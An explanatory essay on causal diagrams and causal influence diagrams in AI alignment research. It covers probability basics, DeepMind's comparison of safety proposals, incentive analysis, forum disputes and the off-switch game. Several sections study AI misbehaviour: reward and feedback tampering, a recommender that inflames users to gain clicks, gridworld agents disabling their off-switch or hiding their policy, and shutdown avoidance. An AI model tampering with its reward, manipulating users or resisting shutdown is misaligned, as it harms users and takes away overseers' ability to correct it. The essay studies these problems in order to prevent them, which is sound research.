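# Causal and Probabilistic Diagrams as Tools for Settling Disagreements in AI Alignment

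## What the diagrams say and what would count as settling a dispute

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what their designers and users intend. Researchers disagree about how difficult this is, and some experts doubt that losing control of advanced systems is a realistic danger. Carey (2024), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, wrote that consensus is lacking because the case for this danger relies on speculation about the capabilities of future systems. Two people who cannot point to a decisive experiment can still write down what they think depends on what. Some alignment researchers have done this with diagrams, partly in the hope of settling disagreements.

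The diagrams come from statistics, computer science and decision analysis, and all build on the directed acyclic graph (DAG), a set of variables joined by arrows that never lead back to their starting point. The same DAG can have several meanings, so whoever draws one must specify what it means, as the statistician Philip Dawid stressed in *What Is a Causal Graph?* (2024). A Bayesian network is a DAG with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable, given the variables that have arrows into it (its parents). Together the tables determine the probability of every combination of values. A causal graph is a DAG whose arrows mean direct causation, so it also has implications for what would happen if someone set a variable from outside. A causal influence diagram (CID) is a causal graph whose author marks some variables as an agent's decisions and others as what the agent is trying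 to maximise.

### Two coins and a bell

Someone tosses two fair coins, and a bell rings exactly when they match. The diagram is left coin → bell ← right coin, and only four combinations of coins and bell can occur. *Myth, Confusion, and Science in Causal Analysis*, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2009), uses a less reliable bell, which rings with probability 0.75 on a match.

| Left coin | Right coin | Bell | Probability |
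|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Rings | 1/4 |
| Heads | Tails | Silent | 1/4 |
| Tails | Heads | Silent | 1/4 |
| Tails | Tails | Rings | 1/4 |

The probabilities follow from the arrows and three small tables. Each coin has no parents, so its table holds a single number, one half. The bell has two parents, and its table gives the chance of a ring for each pair of tosses: 1 if they match, 0 if they do not. Multiplying gives the whole distribution:

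P(left, right, bell) = P(left) × P(right) × P(bell | left, right)

The same rule, called factorisation, holds for any Bayesian network. The probability of a full combination of values is the product of each variable's probability given its parents. With many variables, this greatly reduces how many numbers are needed. A complete list of probabilities for twenty yes-or-no variables has over a million entries, whereas twenty tables, one per variable, need at most 160 numbers if no variable has more than three parents. Two people can also argue about one table at a time.

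Without knowing whether the bell rang, seeing the left coin doesn't help anyone guess the right one, which lands heads half the time either way. The bell rings only when the coins match, so hearing it rules out every toss in which they differed. In the remaining tosses, a head on the left means a head on the right, even though neither coin influences the other.

The bell is a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. Looking only at cases where a collider takes one value can make its unrelated causes appear related. In *Causal Inference in Statistics*, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) gave the example of a college that awards scholarships for musical talent or for high grades, which are unrelated among people at large. Among scholarship holders, a student with no ear for music very probably has high grades. Epidemiologists found the same effect in birth records, where it bore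 on an old puzzle about smokers' babies.

Now suppose that a cook and a gardener, who can't hear each other, each write down whether the bell rang, and each is right nine times in ten. Their notes agree much more often than they would by chance. If the cook has written "rang", the probability that the gardener has too is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, compared with 50% overall. Neither note affects the other. The bell is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables vary together even if neither affects the other.

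Adjusting for the bell, which means holding it fixed in the analysis, removes the apparent connection between the two notes. Among the tosses where the bell rang, the gardener writes "rang" 90% of the time whatever the cook has written. But adjusting for the bell would mislead a researcher who wanted to know whether the left coin affects the right one, because it would produce a perfect association where there is no effect. The bell is a confounder for the two notes and a collider for the two coins, so whether to adjust for it depends on the question and on the arrows in the diagram. Statisticians have argued at length over whether it is ever right not to adjust for a measured variable.

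These patterns give a general way of reading independence off a graph, called d-separation by Pearl and others. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) sets out the rule as a check on each path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. In a chain (X → Y → Z) or a fork (X ← Y → Z), knowing the middle variable blocks the path. A collider (X → Y ← Z) blocks the path unless we know its value or the value of something downstream of it. If every path is blocked, the two variables are independent whatever numbers are in the tables. The cook's note is downstream of the bell, so reading it links the coins. If the note says "rang" and the left coin shows heads, the right coin shows heads with probability 0.9.

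### Observing a variable and setting it

Suppose that instead of listening for the bell, someone reaches up and rings it by hand. The bell has rung, but the coins remain as unrelated as before, and a head on the left leaves the right coin at fifty-fifty. To represent the act of setting a variable, one erases the arrows into it, gives it the chosen value and leaves every other table alone. Pearl writes this as "do":

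P(right heads | left heads, bell rings) = 1

P(right heads | left heads, do(bell rings)) = 1/2

The notes show the same difference. If we find that the cook wrote "rang", the probability that the gardener also wrote "rang" rises to 82%. If we order the cook to write "rang", that probability stays at 50%, because our order is not evidence about whether the bell rang.

A Bayesian network supports only the calculations about observing. Its arrows have no causal meaning, and Dawid compared them to the construction lines in an architect's plan, which help with the drawing but correspond to nothing in the house. He called the error of reading them as causes "reification". He also objected that common readings of causal graphs rely on terms such as "direct cause" that few people have defined independently of the graph. His remedy is to add a switch to the graph for each variable that someone might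 set. The switch is either idle or fixed at the value imposed on the variable. "Ringing the bell by hand does not affect the coins" then becomes an ordinary claim that the coins are independent of the bell's switch, which an experiment could test.

### Adding a player

Influence diagrams were meant to help people understand one another well before anyone applied them to AI. *Influence Diagram Retrospective* dates them to the mid-1970s and credits them with permitting "high-level graphic communication". In *Influence Diagrams*, Howard and Matheson (2005) presented them as a formal description that computers can process and people of any technical level can easily understand.

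Suppose a player bets on the right coin and wins a prize of 1 for a correct guess. The guess is a decision, the prize is a utility, and arrows into the decision show what the player knows when choosing. The tables in a CID cover everything except the decisions, which come from the player's policy, a rule for choosing based on what the player sees. The best policy has the highest expected utility. A player who only sees the left coin or only hears the bell wins half the time, while a player who does both wins every time. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, a player who already sees the left coin has an incentive to observe the bell, because hearing it raises the highest attainable expected utility from 1/2 to 1.

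The graph alone shows part of this. If the player cannot hear the bell, the only path from the left coin to the right one runs through an unobserved collider, so seeing the left coin cannot help, whatever numbers the tables contain. The bell is directly connected to the right coin, so the graph leaves open that hearing the bell without seeing the left coin might help, although with fair coins it does not. In general, a graph can rule out an incentive, but showing that one is present takes numbers. Alignment researchers have used CIDs mainly to ask which parts of an AI system's surroundings it would gain by influencing.

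### Missing arrows and rival drawings

A diagram's assumptions lie mainly in its missing arrows, because an arrow that is present allows for an influence of any size. If every pair of variables is joined by an arrow, the diagram's product formula is a rule of probability that holds for any data, so the diagram excludes nothing. The coin diagram has no arrow between the coins, which amounts to assuming that neither toss affects the other. It also has no other variable with arrows into both coins, which amounts to assuming that no common cause, such as a conjuror, controls them both. Someone who suspects a conjuror can dispute that specific assumption.

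Data cannot always show who is right. In Carey's example of a lawn with a sprinkler, the sprinkler is on and the grass is healthy 45% of the time, the sprinkler is off and the grass is unhealthy 45% of the time, and each of the two mixed cases occurs 5% of the time. The diagrams sprinkler → grass and grass → sprinkler fit these figures equally well, but they differ on what would happen if somebody laid healthy turf. If the sprinkler affects the grass, new turf has no effect on the sprinkler, and the chance that it is on stays at 50%. If the grass affects the sprinkler, that chance would be 90%. People know the first diagram is correct because they are familiar with sprinklers, not because the figures show it.

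Two DAGs are equivalent in this sense when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose parents have no arrow between them. The chains X → Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z and the fork X ← Y → Z are therefore equivalent, and no set of independence tests can tell them apart, as the survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) explains. Independence tests can distinguish all three from the collider X → Y ← Z. In Pearl, Glymour and Jewell's second bell example, the bell rings if at least one of two coins lands heads. If it rings, the probability that the left coin landed heads is 2/3, which drops to 1/2 if we also learn that the right coin landed heads. Each coin is correlated with the bell, but the coins are correlated with each other only once we know whether the bell rang. Among DAGs on these three variables, only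 the collider fits that pattern without a numerical coincidence. If there may be hidden common causes, however, other diagrams fit as well, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) notes.

The matching bell is worse in this respect. It rings half the time whatever the left coin shows, so the two would look unrelated in a record of only the left coin and the bell, even though the coin helps cause the bell to ring. Pearl and colleagues mention this arrangement in a footnote as a pathological case that depends on exact probabilities. When all three variables are recorded, any two determine the third, and the pattern is symmetrical. Someone who wrongly held that the left coin and the bell jointly decide how the right coin lands could draw left coin → right coin ← bell and match every entry in the table.

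Further assumptions can break such ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists several, including a known time order combined with some technical conditions, and linear relationships whose random errors don't follow a bell curve. These help only if both parties accept them. Experiments usually work better. For example, setting the sprinkler and watching the grass distinguishes the two drawings at once.

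Even experiments leave some questions open, particularly those about blame. Suppose that 90% of watered plots thrive and 10% of dry ones do. One possible explanation is that nine plots in ten need water to thrive and water kills the tenth. Another is that eight need water, one thrives regardless and one dies regardless. Both explanations predict the same results for every experiment that waters some plots and leaves others dry. But if a watered plot dies, the first explanation implies that it would certainly have lived without the sprinkler, and the second that it would certainly have died anyway. Dawid regards this as a serious problem for using causal models to assign responsibility for an outcome.

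### What people can disagree about

Two people quarrelling over the bell could be at odds in several ways, and a diagram does not help equally with all of them.

Two people may disagree about logic. For example, one may say that independent coins can never carry information about each other, even when we know whether the bell rang. The table of four combinations refutes this, and anyone who accepts the set-up has to accept the refutation. They may instead disagree about a fact, such as whether a hidden magnet links the coins. A diagram turns that into a question about one arrow and suggests what to measure, but someone still has to toss the coins to answer it. Or they may agree on every arrow but disagree about a magnitude, such as how often the bell fails to ring when the coins match. A Bayesian network shows how much the final answer changes with that number, which may be hardly at all.

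Sometimes a dispute is only about a word. Two people who would draw the same diagram can disagree about whether the coins are "connected" once the bell has rung, if one takes the word to mean that each coin now reveals the other and the second takes it to mean that one affects the other. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression means. His main example, taken from William James, is an argument over whether a man goes round a squirrel if he circles a tree while the squirrel moves around the trunk to keep the tree between them. One way to test whether a dispute is verbal is to ban the word and see whether the parties can still find something to disagree about. Drawing a diagram has a similar effect, since each variable needs a definite range of values and "connected" does not have one. Chalmers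 counts it as progress if the parties reach either agreement or "clarified substantive disagreement".

The hardest disagreements to settle with a diagram are about which variables matter. If one person wants to add a conjuror to a graph of two coins and a bell, and another thinks the idea absurd, the graph cannot show that this fourth variable belongs there, although data that violate the graph's independences may hint at it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even "direct cause" is relative to the choice of variables, because adding an intermediate step can make a direct cause indirect. People who start from different lists of variables can each draw a faultless diagram without resolving their disagreement.

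### Four outcomes and the evidence for them

When someone brings a diagram into a dispute, four outcomes are possible.

| Outcome | State of the dispute afterwards | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | The parties or their field accept an answer | A written concession, or a change in what practitioners do |
| Moved | The dispute is now about a named assumption or quantity | A derivation from shared premises up to that point, and texts in which the parties argue about what remains |
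| Relabelled | The old dispute continues in new notation | No new derivation, concession or change in practice; each side's diagram has its old conclusion built in |
| Refused | One side will not argue with the diagram | A written rejection of the diagram or the method, or a reply that passes over it |

A derivation alone does not settle a dispute. It shows that anyone who grants the premises should accept the conclusion, but people can reject the premises or fail to notice the proof. A concession is good evidence that one person has changed their mind, but weak evidence that the field has. A change in practice, such as a journal's new guidance to authors, shows that the field has shifted even if the original opponents never conceded.

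It is harder to tell whether a dispute has been moved or only relabelled. If the coin sceptic and the believer in conjurors each draw a diagram, one with the conjuror and one without, they have only relabelled their dispute. If they then agree that the answer depends on whether the coins match more than half the time when tossed in separate rooms, the dispute has moved to that question. Alignment researchers call such a claim a crux, meaning that a person who changed their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question. A moved dispute can last as long as the original one, and the parties may be no closer on the main question, but they know what evidence to look for.

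A missing reply is poor evidence that someone rejects the diagram, since people also leave arguments because they are busy or bored. A written objection is much stronger evidence.

Any study of public disputes relies on a selected sample. If a whiteboard sketch ends an argument in five minutes, nobody publishes it, and a diagram that confused everyone probably goes unpublished too. Published disputes are mostly ones stubborn enough to draw replies, between people who like to write, so success rates among them are weak evidence of how well diagrams work in ordinary use.

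Agreement that follows a diagram may have another cause. New data can prompt one researcher to draw a graph and persuade another to change their mind, in which case the data are a confounder and the graph may have had no effect. A dispute can also end because opponents retire or the field loses interest. Dates help a little, since a concession made before the diagram cannot be due to it. The best evidence is usually the reason people gave at the time, if they gave one.

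## Comparing proposals for safe AI with causal influence diagrams

By 2019 alignment researchers had published many proposals for building advanced AI safely, but each used its own concepts and assumptions, which made them hard to compare. Reward modelling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), for example, are both ways for an AI system to learn what a person wants, and it was not obvious how they differed. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind (2019) redrew these two and several other proposals as CIDs. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can outdo humans at a wide range of cognitive tasks. The researchers announced the paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, and asked readers whether the diagrams were accurate and helpful.

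### The proposals redrawn

The simplest diagram shows ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Each time step has a state of the environment, an action and a reward. The current state and the agent's action affect the next state, and each state determines a reward. The agent sees the current state before it acts.

In reality, some physical device computes the reward, and a capable agent might be able to alter that device. To show this, Everitt and colleagues gave the reward function its own variable at each step. The new diagram contains the path action → reward function → reward, so the agent may gain more by changing how its reward is computed than by improving the state of the world. One known remedy is to have the agent simulate possible futures and score them all with its current reward function, so that later changes to the function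 don't affect the scores.

In reward modelling, people give feedback on the agent's behaviour, for instance by saying which of two attempts they prefer, and a learned model turns that feedback into rewards. In CIRL, a human and an agent act in the same environment and try to maximise the same rewards, but only the human knows what the rewards are, so the agent has to work them out by watching the human. The two diagrams differ in three places.

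| | Reward modelling | CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Path from human preferences to reward | Preferences → feedback → reward | Preferences → reward |
| What the human's input affects | Later rewards | The next state of the environment |
| Does the agent see its rewards? | Yes | Never |

The different paths affect safety. In reward modelling, feedback depends on what the agent has done, so the agent's actions can affect later rewards through the feedback. About two years later, in the report *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues called the resulting problem "feedback tampering", in which an agent influences the people who train its reward model. In CIRL, the reward depends directly on the human's preferences, which the agent has no way to change in the diagram. However, the agent never observes those preferences and must infer them.

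Other proposals concern systems that answer questions. Suppose a system predicts share prices and earns a reward for accuracy. If traders trust it, a forecast that a company's shares will soon be worthless may bankrupt the company and so come true. The diagram shows this as a path from the answer to the state of the world to the reward. To prevent this, Stuart Armstrong proposed a "counterfactual oracle", which is rewarded for being right about a world in which nobody reads its answer. Its diagram contains two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't, and only the second affects the reward.

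In debate, two AI systems argue for rival answers and the user rewards whichever is more convincing. Both systems' statements affect the user's judgement, which determines the rewards. The diagram has no variable for whether the winning answer is true, and Everitt and colleagues noted that the method does not guarantee that it is. Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) starts with a question too hard for the user. Weaker systems answer easier sub-questions, the user combines their answers, and a stronger system learns to produce the combined answer directly. Everitt and colleagues also covered Eric Drexler's model of many limited AI services that use one another's outputs. They drew each service as a separate agent, but admitted that the collection as a whole does not fit naturally into a diagram of agents.

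### What changes an agent's decision

The comparison depends on the idea that certain paths create incentives. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) made this idea precise by defining two new kinds of incentive and proving a rule for identifying each from a graph. In the paper's models, every variable except the decision is a function of its parents and its own random term. One can therefore hold the random terms fixed and ask what would have happened if a single variable had been different.

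A policy responds to a variable X if there is some possible situation in which changing X would change the agent's decision. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. Checking a graph for this takes two steps:

1. Delete the arrow into the decision from any observation that cannot help the agent. These are the observations that are d-separated from the utility the agent can affect, given the decision and everything else the agent sees.
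2. Look for a directed path from X to the decision, meaning one that follows the arrows. If there is none, the graph rules out a response incentive on X.

In a hypothetical example, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. Race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the student's education and later grades. The model sees the school and the student's gender. Gender is unrelated to grades in this example, so step 1 deletes the arrow from gender to the prediction. The path race → high school → prediction remains, so the graph allows a response incentive on race.

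Everitt and colleagues proved that a response incentive on race exists exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, meaning that changing an applicant's race would sometimes change the prediction. Hiding the high school from the model cuts the path and removes the incentive. Knowing the applicant's race would still improve the model's predictions, because race would now be a clue to the school, so the designers also have to prevent the model from inferring race from other data. In other settings a response incentive is desirable, and designers may well want an AI system to have one on its shutdown button.

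### What an agent gains by influencing

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when its decision can raise its utility by way of that variable. The formal test compares two situations. In one, the agent makes its optimal decision and everything follows as usual. In the other, the agent makes the same decision, but X takes the value it would have had under some other decision d. Writing X(d) for that value, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if some d gives

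E[utility with X set to X(d) | what the agent sees] ≠ E[utility | what the agent sees]

for every optimal policy. E stands for the expected value.

The graphical rule is simpler than the one for response incentives. A graph allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. Without such a path, either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect the utility, so the two expectations are equal. The other half of the proof shows that for any graph with such a path, we can choose functions that make the incentive exist. The rule therefore identifies every case in which the graph alone is enough to rule out the incentive.

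The main example is a system that recommends posts and tries to maximise clicks. The recommender has a model of the user's original opinions. The posts may change those opinions, and both the posts and the changed opinions affect clicks. The path posts → changed opinions → clicks means that the recommender may have an incentive to change what the user thinks. It has no incentive to change the user's original opinions, because nothing it does can affect them, although it would gain if it could.

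To illustrate the definition with invented numbers, suppose that the recommender can choose a calm feed or an angry one. A user whose opinions haven't changed clicks on 50% of calm posts and 40% of angry ones. The calm feed doesn't change the user's opinions, but the angry feed inflames them, and an inflamed user clicks on 80% of angry posts. The recommender therefore chooses the angry feed. If the user saw the angry feed but had the opinions that the calm feed would have left, clicks would fall to 40%, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

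Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones, with the predictions coming from a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. This removes the arrow from changed opinions to the reward. With the numbers above, the calm feed now scores 50% and the angry one 40%, so the recommender chooses the calm feed. It still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it offers posts that the user would like. But the click model must predict what the original user would do. If its training data came from users whom earlier posts had already angered, the incentive to change users' opinions could return. Everitt and colleagues suggested training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if users saw it on its own.

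The redesigned recommender can still change the user's opinions. If a user whose opinions had not changed would click on 60% of angry posts, it would choose the angry feed and inflame the user. The change in opinions would then be a side effect, which instrumental control incentives do not cover. Both versions of the recommender would show the angry feed, but only the one that maximises real clicks would gain from the inflamed opinions.

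### Readers' objections in 2019

The first person to comment in detail on the Alignment Forum praised the layout and the diagrams but disputed the claim that counterfactual oracles remove the incentive to manipulate people. One way to train such an oracle is to hide its answer from everyone on some occasions. Only on these occasions does the oracle get a reward, which an automated system gives after comparing the prediction with the outcome. The commenter asked why the oracle could not manipulate the automated system, and how anyone would know that the system measures the right quantity. Everitt, replying for the authors, agreed that "the argument is only valid under the assumptions that you mention".

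This part of the dispute narrowed to whether the oracle's answer can corrupt the automated system. If it can, the diagram is missing a path from the answer to the reward, and both sides could see that the conclusion depended on that path being absent. The commenter noticed the problem by asking how the scoring would work in practice, though, and also had a broader worry that adding an arrow to the diagram does not address: clever engineering of this kind tends to produce safety measures that seem secure only because people fail to see how to break them.

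The same commenter objected to the claim that incentives in the diagram predict how a trained agent behaves. Everitt and colleagues had argued that an agent still acts as if it were maximising its training reward after training ends, even though it may no longer receive rewards. The commenter replied that the goal one would infer from watching a trained agent often differs from the reward used in training. Everitt called this a "fair point" and said that he and his colleagues should probably weaken the claim. In another forum discussion, he described the possibility of such a gap as convincing and said that research on it complements his own work on how incentives arise from a given objective. There is a separate dispute over whether trained agents seek reward at all, and marking a variable in a CID as the agent's utility assumes an answer to it.

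Charlie Steiner, another commenter, doubted that the diagrams were useful. He argued that each box in a diagram stands for a complicated function, and that you usually learn much more about an AI system from what is inside the boxes than from how they are connected. People can also divide the same system into boxes in different ways, he said, and the diagrams for CIRL and IDA divided things so differently that comparing them made little sense. He had once drafted his own diagram scheme for systems that learn human values, and had decided that it worked for a few standard cases but was more trouble than it was worth for the rest.

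Everitt accepted that the boxes were a choice, and said most of the diagrams had gone through several rounds of splitting and combining them. But he thought the mismatch came from the proposals themselves. In CIRL, roughly, the agent somehow infers human preferences from human actions, while IDA is a fairly detailed training recipe. The proposals were "already like apples and oranges", he wrote, and people notice this by drawing them. He had also looked at diagrams of information flow, but found that they lacked the precise meaning that causal graphs and CIDs have.

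Steiner called these "all good points" but did not say that he now found the diagrams useful. He asked whether Everitt was using them mainly to communicate, or as a kind of metaphor. His objection about boxes is serious, because the choice of boxes can hide a problem such as reward tampering from anyone who doesn't already suspect it. The 2019 paper noted that one can draw the reward function as a separate variable or leave it inside the state of the environment. A reader can see the path by which an agent tampers with its reward if the function is separate, but otherwise the diagram shows only that the agent has an incentive to influence the state, which is true of every useful agent.

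Everitt argued that the diagrams organise problems people already know about. In a later forum comment on reward tampering, he wrote that every problem he had studied corresponded to an "undesired path" in a CID, and that basically all the proposed solutions were ways of removing that path. He counted this among the most useful insights of several years' work. At least one later reader partly agreed, saying that the diagram of reward modelling had made the method easier to grasp, but doubted that known safety problems follow from the diagrams, because whoever draws them has so much freedom.

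The only two clear changes of position in the thread were Everitt's, who accepted limits on claims in his own paper because readers objected to its assumptions. Nobody in the thread said that a diagram had changed their mind about which proposal was safer.

### Christiano's doubts

In a public question session in 2021, someone asked Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed IDA, how valuable he found several theoretical lines of research, including the work on causal incentives. He warned that his thoughts were half-baked. He liked the idea of analysing reinforcement learning systems in this way and of getting researchers in that field to think formally about incentives, but he had three doubts.

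Christiano expected most of the systems people want to deploy to have problematic control incentives, so rejecting every system that has one would leave little to use, even if the analysis found every such incentive. He also thought that if these incentives are unavoidable, researchers need to know in detail how a particular agent responds to them, and once they know that, they may not need the general framework. Finally, he thought the existing approach missed important incentives. Suppose one agent predicts the world and another chooses actions to get favourable predictions from the first. Christiano wanted to say that the combined system has an incentive to manipulate the world, but he didn't see an easy way to express that in the formalism.

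A researcher on causal incentives replied that they basically agreed on the facts but took a more favourable view of the programme's potential. The group was starting to study incentives that arise as side effects, and was developing diagrams with several agents, which the researcher was fairly confident would handle Christiano's example. In response to the point about detail, the researcher said the group had privately discussed more specific quantities, such as whether a particular decision causes a particular outcome. The researcher strongly agreed that removing all control incentives was infeasible. A more modest goal was to take important variables one at a time, such as a shutdown button or a person's values, and prove either how to remove the incentive to influence them or why it can't be removed under realistic assumptions. A proof of impossibility might justify putting more resources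 into other approaches.

The researcher also conceded that the group hadn't engaged much with safety problems in the previous year, partly because its projects had to fit into people's doctorates. The two still disagreed only about how useful the research would turn out to be, and neither used a diagram to argue the point. The researcher proposed to test its usefulness by applying causal analysis and its alternatives to a range of safety problems.

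The group did have one result that bears on how particular agents respond to incentives. Everitt and colleagues described a study of what different learning algorithms do when a human can interrupt the agent or override its actions. The researchers drew a separate diagram for each algorithm, based on what its learning rule assumes about the effects of an interruption:

- *Black-box optimisation* tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn the most reward, so it takes every effect of an interruption into account. The analysis predicted that the resulting agents would hide their policy and disable their off-switch.
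- *Q-learning* updates its estimates as if the agent will always be free to take the best next action. The analysis predicted neither behaviour.
- *Empirical SARSA* learns from the actions that actually occur, including overridden ones. It takes account of later interruptions but ignores the effect of an interruption on the current action. The analysis predicted that these agents would disable the off-switch without hiding their policy.

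Tests in gridworlds, small simulated environments made of squares, matched the predictions. This is better evidence for the method than the 2019 comparison, because the experiments could have contradicted the diagrams. The work also partly answers Steiner, since the researchers used arrows to show a difference in learning rules, which are inside a box. But they knew those rules exactly and could test them in small environments, while nobody has that kind of knowledge about what a large language model has learned.

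### Carey's assessment

Ryan Carey, a co-author of *Agent Incentives*, reviewed the programme in his 2024 thesis. He thought it had made questions about AI safety more precise and better organised. His main evidence was a 2022 paper by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, which treated a range of safety concerns as instrumental control incentives on "delicate" parts of the environment, such as users' preferences. The paper also showed that several proposed solutions had the same form, in which the agent pursues its objective along some causal paths and ignores others. Carey called the programme only a partial success as a source of safer designs. Farquhar and colleagues had reduced how much a recommender changed its users' preferences, but only in a toy model. Another group had applied a behavioural version of the instrumental control incentive to language models, but there were few other attempts.

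He thought one reason was that the method requires a lot of causal knowledge. To stop a recommender from manipulating its users, a designer needs to know either how the recommender represents the manipulation or how users' preferences would develop without it. Most leading AI systems did not use explicit causal models, and data on users can be expensive.

A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt offers some hope of getting the causal knowledge from the agent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates the idea with an agent that chooses between two treatments. If it chooses optimally and we know its utility, the point where it switches from one treatment to the other reveals its implicit estimates of their effects. According to the theorem, in almost all CIDs that meet certain technical conditions, the behavior of an agent that performs nearly optimally under every local change to its environment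 determines an approximate causal model of whatever affects its utility. The model is exact if the agent performs perfectly.

Carey pointed out that real AI systems cannot adapt to every possible change, so they may lack such a model. Even if a system has one, it may be spread over thousands or millions of numerical weights, where designers cannot easily read or alter it. A redesigned system might also perform worse than the unsafe original.

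His next criticism was that the graphical rules show whether an incentive may be present but not how strong it is, a limit that *Agent Incentives* had already acknowledged. In the example of the two feeds, suppose inflamed users click on 51% of angry posts instead of 80%. The graph is the same and the recommender still chooses the angry feed, but its advantage over the calm feed falls from thirty percentage points to one. A company might easily give up one point to protect its users' opinions but be reluctant to give up thirty. Carey advised researchers to start from safety problems and use incentive concepts where they help, rather than develop the concepts first and look for uses afterwards.

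Measuring the strength of an incentive is difficult because the definitions combine outcomes from situations that cannot both occur. The recommender's incentive depends on how a user would react to an angry feed while holding the opinions that a calm feed would have given them. Nobody can show the same user both feeds in the same circumstances. The same difficulty arose over whether the sprinkler had killed a plot of grass. Carey did not think this difficulty mattered much to someone who only wants to use the graph to rule out an incentive. To measure an incentive with realistic data, he wrote, researchers will have to assume that certain quantities are independent or find definitions that are easier to test.

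### Two diagrams with the same results

An appendix to Carey's thesis gives a small example of how much can depend on one arrow. An agent chooses D, which is 0 or 1, and a second variable W always equals D. In one diagram, the utility is U = W + D, so W and D both have arrows into U. In the other, U = 2D, and W has no arrow into U.

| Decision | W | Utility if U = W + D | Utility if U = 2D |
|---|---|---|---|
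| D = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D = 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The two versions produce the same results under any policy, including one that picks D at random, and the best choice in both is D = 1. The test for an instrumental control incentive on W keeps D at 1 but sets W to 0, the value it would have had if the agent had chosen D = 0. The utility then falls from 2 to 1 if U = W + D, so the agent has an incentive to control W, but stays at 2 if U = 2D, so there is no such incentive.

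Suppose D = 1 is the angry feed, W = 1 means the user's opinions have become inflamed, and U measures clicks. In the first diagram, half of the clicks happen because the user's opinions have become inflamed. In the second, people simply click more on angry posts, and the change in their opinions is a side effect. A critic who accuses the recommender of profiting from manipulation could draw the first diagram, and a company that denies it could draw the second. If opinions always follow the feed exactly, no data on feeds, opinions and clicks can show who is right.

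An experiment could do so by changing W without changing D, for instance by showing users the angry feed while something else keeps their opinions calm. People's opinions also vary for other reasons, and this variation may help if nothing else affects both opinions and clicks. Sometimes no experiment is necessary. Everitt and colleagues noted that causal relationships often follow from how engineers have designed an agent and its objective. Anyone who can read the code that computes a reward can check whether W is an input, though they can't check what happens in a user's mind this way.

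Carey used the example to argue for diagrams in which every arrow is causal. Earlier researchers on influence diagrams used a weaker requirement, which both drawings satisfy as descriptions of the same situation. But if W affects U, only the first drawing gives the right answer about incentives. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) offers a procedure for drawing the arrows into utility. The procedure divides the total value into contributions from individual variables, creates a utility node for each nonzero contribution, and connects that node to the variable and its direct effects. Two people who follow it will draw the same arrows if they start from the same causal graph and agree on which variables contribute value. The critic and the company could still disagree about whether inflamed opinions contribute value.

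### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have continued to use these tools, mostly to define problems and prove results about designs. *MONA* (2025) applies the rule for instrumental control incentives to a training method meant to reduce multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to earn reward in ways its designers did not intend. Under this rule, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has control incentives on all the states and rewards that follow its action. An agent trained with MONA looks only one step ahead, and an overseer's approval stands in for longer-term consequences, so its control incentives cover only the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval. The graph therefore does not rule out an agent that gains by winning approval it doesn't deserve.

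*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses CIDs to state the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists earlier uses of CIDs and related models in AI safety, including analysing reward tampering, designing recommenders that do not polarise their users' politics, and defining what it means for an AI system to be honest, deceptive or manipulative. Several groups now state their problems in this notation, which is a limited change in practice, but it is not evidence that people who disagreed about a proposal came to agree.

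*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) examines incentives in AI systems that assist one person over a long period. It calls the work of Everitt and colleagues "descriptive" because their analysis starts with a causal graph and derives the incentives that an agent already has. It proposes instead to build an incentive into a running system and measure how much the system's behaviour changes. By that measure, an incentive that never enters the agent's decision problem has no effect, regardless of what a diagram implies.

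## Whether an uncertain AI would accept being shut down

A system that has been switched off cannot achieve its goal, so almost any goal gives a capable AI system some reason to avoid shutdown, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues called a system "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists people's attempts to correct it or turn it off, does not deceive its programmers, and keeps safety measures such as a shutdown button in working order. They tried to produce this behaviour by adjusting a system's utility function, but at best they could make the system indifferent to whether anyone pressed the button.

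*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argued that a machine that is trying to do what a person wants, but is unsure what that is, gains by letting the person switch it off. Critics replied that the argument fails when the machine has a wrong model of people or becomes certain what the person wants.

### The off-switch game

A robot wants to do whatever is best for a person, but does not know whether its plan would benefit them. It can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth +1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and that the person knows which value is correct and never makes a mistake.

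| Robot's move | Plan is good (60%) | Plan is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the person | +1 | 0 | 0.6 |

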